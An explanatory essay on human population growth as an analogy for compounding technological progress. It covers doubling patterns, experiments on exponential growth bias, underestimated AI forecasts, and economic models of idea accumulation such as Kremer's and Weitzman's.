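# Human population growth as an analogy for compounding technological progress, and where it breaks down

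## What doubling means, and what the population example shows

Human population growth is a common analogy for compounding technological progress. People have children who grow up and have children of their own, and a technology can similarly help its users develop the next one. Economists have built models on the comparison, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to ask whether progress could speed up sharply once machines do research. The analogy holds only in part, because ideas accumulate by discovery rather than reproduction, and in many growth models each doubling of technology takes longer than the one before unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

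Growth by doubling can follow three quite different patterns, and what a claim about doubling implies depends heavily on which one the writer means. The arithmetic is simple and can be illustrated with human population.

### Adam and Eve

*1960* (Alexander, 2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, starts with a Garden of Eden that has infinite resources. Two people live there, and the population doubles every generation. The second generation has 4 people, the third has 8, and generation n has 2ⁿ. Generation 64, about 1,500 years later, has 2⁶⁴ people, or roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

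This is the old riddle of the chessboard, in which a ruler agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The whole board takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, one fewer than the number of people in Eden's 64th generation. The ruler doesn't foresee how much of the total falls on the last few squares. Similarly, Eden's generation 64 has exactly two more people than all 63 earlier generations put together. Generation 33, just past the halfway point, has 8.6 billion members, a little more than the present population of the world. The 31 doublings after that multiply the figure by about two billion.

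The essay describes the final number, 2⁶⁴, as about a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, which is too high. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022, and 2⁶⁴ is about 158 million times that. The 117 billion may be an overestimate, since it assumes an average life expectancy of about 10 years for most of human history, and therefore about 80 births a year per 1,000 people. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a personal project, disputes this assumption because almost no documented population had a life expectancy below 20 for long. It uses 24 years for farming peoples and estimates that 66 billion people have ever lived, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. 2⁶⁴ is about 280 million times the 66 billion estimate. The objection about life expectancy looks sound. The project describes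 its Paleolithic figures as guesswork, but they contribute only about 3 billion of the total.

The ratio would be a billion only if 18 billion people had ever lived, which is well below either estimate. This error hardly affects the illustration, because a population that doubles every generation grows sixfold in fewer than three generations. By generation 67, the claim is true even with the larger estimate.

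Some definitions follow from the example. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. The growth rate is the increase per unit of time as a fraction of the quantity's current size, usually in percent per year. The generation time is the time one round of a feedback loop takes, here from a parent's birth to a child's. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and a constant rate means a constant doubling time. If a population starts at N₀ and grows continuously at rate g, its size after t years is N₀e^(gt). It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, and so:

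doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts the fastest growth of world population at 2.1% a year, in 1968. At that rate, a population doubles in 0.693 / 0.021 = 33 years. At half that rate, it doubles in 66 years. Eden's population grows faster than the world's ever has. Its 64 generations in 1,500 years mean a doubling about every 23 years, or growth of about 3% a year.

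In Eden the doubling time equals the generation time only because each couple raises exactly four children who become parents in turn. Benjamin Franklin reasoned similarly about colonial America in the 1750s, in a passage quoted in Lohr's *Benjamin Franklin and Exponential Growth*. Franklin estimated eight births per marriage, assumed that half the children grew up, took 20 as the usual age of marriage, and concluded that the population must at least double every 20 years. If each couple had raised three children to adulthood, every generation would have been 1.5 times the size of the last, and doubling would have taken 1.7 generations, or 34 years. The doubling time therefore depends on both the length of a generation and how much the population grows in each one.

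### Doublings that get shorter

The second illustration in Slate Star Codex keeps the doublings and drops the steady pace. Suppose that 100 million people are alive in AD 1 and that the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250 and the next 125. There are 200 million people in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. (The starting figure is there for convenience. The Population Reference Bureau estimate for AD 1 is 300 million.)

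If the intervals keep halving, there is no last doubling, yet all of them together take a finite time:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years

Each doubling uses up half of the time remaining before the year 2000. When 1,000 years remain, the next doubling takes 500; when 250 remain, it takes 125. A single formula covers the whole series:

N = C / (t* − t)

Here N is the population, t is the year, t* is the end date, 2000, and C is a constant, 200 billion. N doubles each time the number of years left until t* halves. At the start, year 0, 2,000 years remain, so N is 200 billion divided by 2,000, or 100 million. In 1750, 250 years remain, so N is 800 million.

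This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the population. The rate at any moment is 1 / (t* − t), or equivalently N / C, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate and adds four times as many people a year. In the example, the rate is 0.05% a year at the start, 0.1% in the year 1000 and 1% in 1900. Dividing ln 2 by the rate no longer gives the doubling time, because that formula assumes a constant rate. Using the starting rate, it predicts a first doubling in 1,386 years, but the population actually doubles in 1,000 because the rate rises during that time.

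People often call both patterns "exponential". Roodman warns readers about this early on, because the world economy has, over the long run, doubled faster as it got bigger. The two patterns differ in kind. An exponential curve eventually passes any given number but has a finite value on every date, while the hyperbola in the example has no value in the year 2000.

That date is a finite-time singularity, the date at which an equation for growth reaches infinity. No population can become infinite, so the singularity is a property of the equation, and some assumption in the equation must fail before t*, perhaps long before. In this example, we can estimate roughly when. Alexander points out that even in Eden a population could not more than double in a generation. By about 1953, 47 years before the singularity, the hyperbola requires the next doubling to fit into one Eden generation, and later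 doublings to take less. The population on the hyperbola at that point is 4.3 billion, still far from infinite.

People who fit such curves to real data have mostly read the end date this way. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published an equation in which population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, but they were evidently joking about the day. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated a date of 2052, give or take ten years, and took it as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They thought the change had already begun, because population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity.

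Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. Suppose the nth doubling takes 1,000/n years, so the intervals run 1,000, 500, 333, 250, 200 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the population is finite at every date. If the intervals stop shrinking at a floor, such as the generation time, growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. A singularity requires the intervals to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Even a mild constant ratio is enough. If the first doubling took 1,000 years and each later one took nine tenths as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would take 10,000 years. A record of shortening doubling times is therefore good evidence of acceleration but much weaker evidence for any particular end date.

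### Doublings that get longer

If the rule is reversed, so that each doubling takes twice as long as the last (1,000 years, then 2,000, then 4,000), the population grows in a straight line, adding 100 million people every 1,000 years. It grows without limit, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero because the same addition is a shrinking share of the total. All three patterns in the table start at 100 million people and take 1,000 years to double the first time.

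| Doubling | Population after it | Constant: length (year reached) | Shrinking: length (year reached) | Lengthening: length (year reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 1,000 (1000) | 1,000 (1000) | 1,000 (1000) |
| 2 | 400 million | 1,000 (2000) | 500 (1500) | 2,000 (3000) |
| 3 | 800 million | 1,000 (3000) | 250 (1750) | 4,000 (7000) |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1,000 (4000) | 125 (1875) | 8,000 (15,000) |
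| 5 | 3.2 billion | 1,000 (5000) | 62.5 (1937) | 16,000 (31,000) |
| 10 | 102 billion | 1,000 (10,000) | 2 (1998) | 512,000 (1,023,000) |
| Infinity reached | | never | 2000 | never |

All three populations start at the same size, as the first row shows. Between then and the year 1000, their sizes are a misleading guide to their later growth. In the year 500 the straight line is at 150 million, the exponential at 141 million and the hyperbola at 133 million. The hyperbolic population will later explode, but at this point it is the smallest of the three, and it also began with the lowest growth rate.

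The test for any growing quantity is therefore whether its successive doubling times are constant, shrinking or lengthening. The test requires at least two doublings, and more where the early figures are rough, as they are for most of human history. It must also specify the quantity, because population, output and the level of technology can give different answers over the same century. Roodman observes, for example, that growth in total economic activity has slackened less than growth in population. A lengthening doubling time does not imply stagnation. In the last column of the table, the population is still gaining 100 million people every 1,000 years after a million years. Economists who argue that each doubling of technology takes longer than the last are making a claim about proportional growth, which leaves room for very large gains.

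### Why population, and what the example leaves out

Population is the usual example of compounding because everyone knows that parents have children who may become parents themselves. Few people have the same feel for compound interest, or for steady compounding in general, and they tend to underestimate it. Mathematicians have long used population examples for this reason. Euler's 1748 textbook, *Introductio in Analysin Infinitorum*, taught logarithms with problems about population. In one, six people after the Flood become a million in 200 years, which requires growth of about a sixteenth each year. Euler thought this rate was not especially large given how long people lived then. He added that two more centuries at the same rate would produce over 166 billion people, far more than the Earth could support.

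The most famous version came in 1798, when the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus wrote that population, "when unchecked, goes on doubling itself every twenty-five years". Malthus called this a geometrical ratio, and it is exponential growth at about 2.8% a year. The figure came from the United States, where food was plentiful and people married early, and Malthus thought population could grow even faster. He contrasted this with a food supply that could at best grow by equal additions, the straight-line growth in the table's last column. If both double in the first 25 years, population doubles again in the next 25, while food takes 50 years to double again and another 100 to double after that. After a century there are 16 times as many people and 5 times as much food.

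Malthus's argument adds resources, one of the things missing from the bare illustration. Slate Star Codex makes the same correction by moving from Eden to an island with enough coconuts for 100 people. Once the population reaches 100, any further growth ends in starvation, so it never doubles again. The earlier doublings would not have revealed this limit, since a population can double at a regular pace until it reaches one.

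The Eden example also leaves out couples' ability to choose how many children to have, since every couple has four. In the twentieth century, people in many countries began to have fewer children than their resources could support. This was part of the demographic transition, in which birth rates followed death rates down as incomes rose. Growth slowed among people who had more food than their ancestors, which the island of coconuts would not lead anyone to expect.

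Finally, the essay gives no reason for the growth rate in its second illustration. In Eden, the rate depends on the number of children and the age of the parents. In the second illustration, the essay simply stipulates that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Parenthood cannot account for that, because if family size and the age at parenthood stay the same, a larger population has proportionally more births and the percentage rate does not change. A family tree can therefore explain exponential growth but nothing faster. Hyperbolic growth requires something that raises the growth rate as the population rises, and the usual candidate is that more people come up with more ideas.

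## Experiments on how people judge compounding growth

Teachers and forecasters tell stories about chessboards and Gardens of Eden because most people guess far too low when extending a compounding series. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have run experiments on it since the 1970s. In one experiment, the median answer was 1.5% of the correct one.

### Pollution and duckweed

The earliest published experiment appears to be *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), in which the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria had people extend a rising index of pollution. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, and if this continues the index reaches 22,026 in 1980. Timmers and Wagenaar expected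 many readers to find that hard to believe.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the 1975 answers with a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. An accurate person would have a β of 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people predict as much growth over five years as actually occurs in one. Someone extending the index this way would predict 403 for 1980, which it actually reaches in 1976.

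As the title of the 1978 article indicates, giving people more of the series didn't improve their guesses. Timmers and Wagenaar also presented an inverted series, an index that falls from 22,026 in 1971 to 403 in 1975 and would reach 3 by 1980 at that rate. It shrinks each year by the same factor that the rising series grows, as the figures would if a planner reported land per person instead of people per square kilometre. People judged falling series much better, though part of the improvement may simply be because a falling series can only move towards zero.

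The pond-and-duckweed problem replaces the abstract index with something people can picture. In an old French riddle for children, a water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. It covers half the pond on day 29, but only about 3% on day 25 and 0.1% on day 20. In three experiments with duckweed in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated its growth too. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that the bias persists when researchers pay for correct answers, and that it also appears among people with more mathematical training or experience of growth processes.

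In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more all the same. Hamann sees the case partly as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential growth. The β of 0.2 may therefore be unreliable, but other researchers have found the same bias with different tasks and different people. The bias doesn't seem to be a general weakness at extending trends. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, and their answers for straight lines were precise and largely unbiased.

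### Growth rates or doubling times

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study the bias using a process people heard about every day. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. They excluded students of mathematics, engineering and the natural sciences.

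The students read about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease. Some were told that cases grow by 26% a day, and others that cases double every 3 days, which is the same rate. They then estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. Ten doublings multiply 974 by 1,024, so the answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among students given the growth rate, equivalent to about four doublings, and 256,000 among those given the doubling time, equivalent to about eight.

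Other students got the reverse question, how long the country would take to reach a million cases. All of them also answered a version with slower growth (9% a day, or a doubling every 8 days) and a question about the benefit of slowing the disease from the fast rate to the slow one. The last column of the table gives the share of students who erred in the direction of the bias by estimating too few cases, too long a wait or too small a benefit.

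| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times | Share biased (rates / doubling times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% / 41% |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% / 87% |
| Days to a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% / 21% |
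| Days to a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% / 28% |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% / 36% |

In every row, fewer students showed the bias when given doubling times, although the differences in the two rows on slowing growth could be chance. Asking for a length of time also helped, particularly when growth was fast. This is partly arithmetic, since an error of two doublings makes an estimate of cases wrong by a factor of four but an estimate of time wrong by only six days. The arithmetic can't explain why fewer students erred in the same direction. However, the correct answer was 30 days and a month is a natural guess, which may have made the students look more accurate than they were.

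Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, a version of the doubling-time formula for mental arithmetic, to anyone who has only a growth rate. For growth of 9% a day, dividing 72 by 9 gives a doubling time of 8 days.

The students' answers can also be used to test explanations of how people guess. Someone who added 26% of the original 974 cases each day would reach about 8,600 after 30 days, which isn't far below the median of 15,000. The economists Levy and Tasoff have proposed that intuition is a weighted average of linear growth and the true curve. To match the medians for students who had growth rates, the true curve would need a weight of less than 1% when growth is fast and about 15% when it is slow. Wagenaar's formula does somewhat better, but with α fixed at 1 it still needs a β of 0.39 in one case and 0.63 in the other. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued from an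 earlier experiment that guesses follow a polynomial, a curve such as t² that bends upwards but eventually falls behind any exponential. It is much better established that people guess low than how they arrive at the guess, and *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, a more recent experiment, describes the findings on the origins of the bias as conflicting.

### Attempts to correct the error

Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Among the Swiss students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most other participants had guessed too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves. People are also poor judges of how much they would benefit from help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and the amount people would pay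 was barely related to how much the help was worth to them.

Lammers and colleagues had more success with three online studies of American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses rose in an almost straight line and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives' guesses were closer to a straight line than liberals' were. This study is weaker evidence than the Swiss one because participants had to know or remember real figures. A person with only a vague idea of the total might well give similar numbers for every day, however well they understood compounding.

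In the second study, half the participants read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, though the warning only partly removed the error. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the total 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was a single doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final total. In both studies, the participants given the warning or the intermediate steps also supported social distancing more than the others did.

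Wagenaar and Timmers had concluded that people's errors come mostly from misjudging the growth factor, which they then apply consistently. But in the third study, the Americans in both groups and half the Swiss students were given the doubling time, and many still went wrong. They must have had trouble with the repeated multiplication too, which would explain why taking the doublings one at a time made such a difference.

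### Curves that the experimenter supplies

Most of these tasks have a correct answer because the experimenter has fixed the doubling time. They show that people misread a given curve, not that technology or anything else follows it. This is easy to forget with the older experiments, in which people saw a few numbers and had to infer the rule. Someone who saw a pollution index go from 3 to 148 could reasonably doubt that pollution could rise another 150-fold in five years. The world population growth rate peaked in 1968, so a forecaster who guessed somewhat below the constant-rate curve that year would have been right.

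None of these experiments asked people to extend a series in which each doubling takes steadily less time, or steadily more, than the last, though both patterns are central to arguments about technology. The nearest test is the Swiss question about slowing the disease, in which the doubling time changes once, from 3 days to 8. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) compared students' direct estimates of the cases avoided with the number implied by subtracting their estimate for the slow disease from their estimate for the fast one. Among students who met the slowing question first, the direct estimates were only about 37% of the implied number when growth was described with growth rates, and about 14% when it was described with doubling times. People therefore seem to be worse at judging a change in the pace of growth than at judging either pace alone, and here doubling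 times didn't help. We can only guess whether the same would hold for doubling times that keep changing. Schonger and Sele do mention a common misconception that all growth is either linear or exponential, and a person who holds it would not recognise hyperbolic growth as a separate kind.

People also misjudge quantities that build up without compounding. Dutt and Gonzalez (2011), in *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity*, describe a tendency to assume that a stock, such as money in an account or carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, follows the same shape as the flow into it. If the flow is constant, the stock rises in a straight line, but people who assume this will expect it to stay level. People could make the same mistake about a stock of ideas, even if new ideas never made the next ones easier to find.

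### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have recently guessed low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

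Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

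One of Todd's own explanations for the low forecasts fits exponential growth bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. (The comparison breaks down near the top, since a score of 94% can't double.) Todd's other explanation is uncertainty about the growth rate. Unlike the Swiss students, who were given the doubling time, the forecasters had to guess it. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it produces low forecasts when the faster trend continues.

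The forecasting errors are also not independent. If AI improved faster than expected during one 18-month period, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue would all be too low, so many underestimates may provide little more evidence than one.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, and Todd thinks AI has advanced only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. If forecasters generally underestimated compounding growth, their benchmark forecasts should have been too low as well.

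Experts and superforecasters have both since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. They may have raised them because they had misjudged compounding, or because they had learned that the trend was faster than they thought. To tell which, researchers would have to give forecasters the growth rate first and see whether they still guessed low.

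## Theory: how people multiply and how ideas accumulate

AI forecasters have to guess a growth rate, but demographers can calculate one for a human population from two numbers. R₀ is the average number of surviving daughters per woman, and T is the generation time. (Demographers count daughters because the number of women limits the number of births.) Each generation is R₀ times the size of the one before, so:

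growth rate ≈ ln(R₀) / T

If each woman has two surviving daughters and a generation lasts 25 years, the population grows by ln 2 / 25 ≈ 2.8% a year and doubles every 25 years, as Malthus believed the American population did. If R₀ is 1, women exactly replace themselves and the population doesn't grow, however short the generations are. The formula is approximate because women have children at a range of ages.

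Each extra child raises the growth rate less than the one before. Four surviving daughters per woman instead of two would double the rate to 5.5% a year, but it would take 16 to double it again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) calls growth "explosive" when the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. For a human population to grow that fast with 25-year generations, each woman would need about 700 surviving daughters.

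### The human ceiling

The usual example of very high fertility is the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about 10 children each. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* treats this as the theoretical maximum for an average family. If a woman had ten children two years apart, starting at age 20, her average age at their births would be 29. About five of the children would be daughters. If all the daughters survived and did the same, the population would grow by ln(5) / 29 = 5.5% a year and double every 12 or 13 years.

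That calculation leaves out early deaths and women who have no children, so a realistic ceiling is lower. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz, 2014) puts the maximum between 1% and 10% a year, given the length of pregnancy, the slow growth of children and the age at which parents stop having them. *Archaeological Support for the Three-Stage Expansion of Modern Humans across Northeastern Eurasia* (Hamilton and Buchanan, 2010) uses about 4% in its model of how people settled Siberia and the Americas.

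The Amish have come close to 4% annual growth for more than a century. Holmes, in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, reports that their numbers in the United States rose from 5,000 in 1900 to 404,575 in 2025. That is an average of 3.5% a year, or a doubling about every 20 years. The exact rate is uncertain. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, found published doubling times of 20 to 23 years, but most came with no explanation, and one relied on counts of church districts, which vary greatly in size. Even a doubling time of 23 years would mean growth of about 3% a year, well above the world's peak of 2.1%.

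Discover's *Ten Myths of Population* points out that very few human populations keep a constant doubling time for long. The Amish are an exception, partly because they live within a much larger society. They have founded new settlements across the United States and Canada, and as farmland became harder to afford, many men went to work in sawmills and furniture workshops. If everyone in the world were Amish, they would have nowhere to expand and no outside customers.

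### Crowding

Populations have usually grown far more slowly than they could. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, Neolithic women had four to six children on average, and at least half of those children died before maturity. That leaves at most 1 to 1.5 surviving daughters per woman, or growth of zero to 1.6% a year with 25-year generations.

Even growth in the upper part of that range cannot have lasted. At 1% a year, a population grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 years. Yet *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* reports that foraging peoples today typically grow by more than 1% a year, with the Hadza of Tanzania at 1.38%. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* finds that growth rates among living foragers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than those archaeologists infer for the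 past. Two possible explanations, which could both be true, are that early forager populations grew quickly between repeated crashes and that modern medicine and less violence have raised the rates researchers see today.

The simplest way to add crowding to the arithmetic is the logistic equation:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

P is the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. The growth rate is close to r when P is small, half of r when P is half of K, and zero when P reaches K. On the island with coconuts for 100 people, with r at 2.8%, the population takes 27 years to grow from 5 to 10, then 29 more to reach 20, 35 more to reach 40, and 65 more to reach 80.

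The equation slows growth gradually, but real crowding can stop it more abruptly. *The Invisible Cliff* describes a simulation in which 20 farmers settle on empty land. Their population grows 1.76% a year for 346 years, with constant birth and death rates, because they can produce more food than they need. Then food runs short, and within 40 years growth falls to about zero. The population settles at about 13,500, with a third less food than it needs and a life expectancy of 30 years instead of 45.

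In both cases the environment fixes the limit. The demographer Joel Cohen proposed a model in which people raise it themselves, and Stutz builds on this. In Cohen's model, each extra person raises the limit, K, by L/P, where P is the current population and L is the population at which adding people stops bringing economies of scale. While P is below L, each new person makes room for more than one, so the room to grow keeps increasing. Once P passes L, each makes room for less than one, and the population gradually catches up with its limit. *We’ve Seen Our Carrying Capacity … And It Is Us* (2014) notes that this produces a long build-up, a surprisingly fast explosion and then a slowdown, and that the curve closely fits estimates of world population since AD 1. The model doesn't specify how people raise the limit, but economists usually answer that they do it by inventing things.

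### How ideas differ from people

The economist Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, builds a theory of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. A design costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, and any number of factories can use it at once. The ability to add belongs to one person, who can only be in one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and both skills disappear when their owners die. People are like the ability to add, since each new one needs another pregnancy and another upbringing. (A trained AI model is closer to the design, although the computers it runs on are rival.)

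Romer describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes. (Romer's article says 2 trillion megabytes, evidently meaning bytes.) With a second factory and another 100 workers, it makes 4 million megabytes with no more design work. If it had also spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million. Doubling every input, including the design work, triples the output. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is the main reason technology can speed up growth in a way that more people or factories alone cannot.

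Ideas can also spread within a single generation. Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene that gives them 10% more surviving children than everyone else. The gene takes 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, to reach half the population. If 1% of people know a better way to plant wheat and each person who knows it teaches one other person a year, half the population knows it in less than seven years. Roodman suggests that before people had language, a technology such as the hand axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors. With language, ideas no longer depended on descent to spread, and printing made them spread faster still.

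However, spreading an idea does not add to the stock of ideas. A second child adds as much to a population as the first, but reinventing the light bulb adds nothing to technology. People have to keep finding new ideas, which slows compounding, particularly if they find the easiest ones first.

Ideas also have no equivalent of R₀. Most inventions lead to few others, while a handful, such as the printing press, help with almost everything that follows. Ideas have no fixed generation time either. An idea in a book can inspire another after a week or after 500 years, because ideas rarely die out. As a result, ideas can multiply faster than any human population could, but their steady growth, unlike a population's, needs a separate explanation.

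### Combining old ideas

A child has two parents, but any number of ideas can combine to form a new one, and the same idea can be used in thousands of combinations. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plants to develop better varieties, then uses the successful ones in further crosses.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates Weitzman's model by starting with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs. Researchers try every pair, and 1% of them are useful, which adds 49 new ideas. In the next round there are 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs, but researchers have already tried 4,950 of those. The table continues the process, rounding down each time.

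| Round | Ideas at start | Untried pairs | New ideas | Growth in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | 8,696% |

For the first few rounds this looks like ordinary exponential growth, though it slows a little in the second round. After that it is much faster, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas.

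Trying out ideas takes time and money, though. Suppose it costs $1 million to test each pair. All of US output in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That is more than enough for round 6 but far too little for round 7. From then on there are always more combinations than anyone can afford to test, and growth depends on how quickly resources for research increase. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since the possibilities are abundant.

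At that point the comparison with reproduction works again. The essay likens such an economy to an animal population with plenty of food. Each technology earns income that pays for a fixed number of "children". But that number stays fixed only if the cost of a test and the share of useful combinations stay the same. If either changes, growth can speed up or slow down.

The number of ideas is also a poor measure of progress, because some are much better than others. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that economic growth can be merely exponential even if the number of combinations people try grows faster than exponentially, provided very good ideas are rare enough. The essay gives an example in which the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve. If the best existing method is average, one new combination in two will beat it. If it is one standard deviation above average,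 about one in six will, and if it is five above, fewer than one in 3 million will. The growing difficulty of beating the best method offsets the faster growth in combinations.

For this to work, researchers must sort through the combinations at almost no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. That is a demanding assumption, because just 266 ideas have as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. If every attempt cost something, Jones's model would predict slowing progress. Recombination can therefore lead to explosive, steady or slowing growth, depending on how hard good combinations are to find.

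### People as a cause of new ideas

Population is one of the causes of technological growth as well as a comparison for it. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop with three assumptions.

Kremer begins with production:

Y = A·N^α

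Output is Y = A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Output per person is Y/N, or A·N^(α−1), which falls as the population grows if A stays the same.

The next assumption comes from Malthus. When income per person is above subsistence level, which we can write as ȳ, the population grows until income has fallen back to ȳ. Setting A·N^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for N gives the population that a given level of technology can support:

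N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer thinks 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, is about a third at most. If it is exactly a third, N is proportional to the cube of A. An invention that raises A by 10% makes everyone 10% richer at first. The population then grows by 33%, and people end up as poor as they were before. In terms of growth rates:

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

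Finally, Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are, and that each invention raises technology by a certain percentage:

growth rate of A = gN

Here g is research productivity per person. Nonrivalry is essential to this step, because everyone can use an invention and its benefit does not shrink when more people share it. Putting the last two equations together gives:

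growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth, and Kremer's model gives the reason for it, which the second illustration in Slate Star Codex lacked. The constant C in that illustration, 200 billion, corresponds to (1 − α)/g. If 1 − α is one third, a billion people would have to improve technology by about 0.17% a year to match that constant. Kremer finds that world population grew roughly hyperbolically for most of history.

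The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the assumption that technology improves faster when there are more people. If technology instead improves at a constant rate whatever the size of the population, the population grows exponentially. If technology does not improve at all, the population rises to the limit the land can support and stays there, much as in the logistic equation.

It doesn't depend on the exact form of that link. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that the same invention matters less when technology is already advanced. Kremer shows that the population's growth rate is then proportional to about N^(2/3). A population eight times as large grows four times as fast, instead of eight times, but growth still accelerates. (This is a special case of an equation by Charles Jones that lets existing technology help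 or hinder research.)

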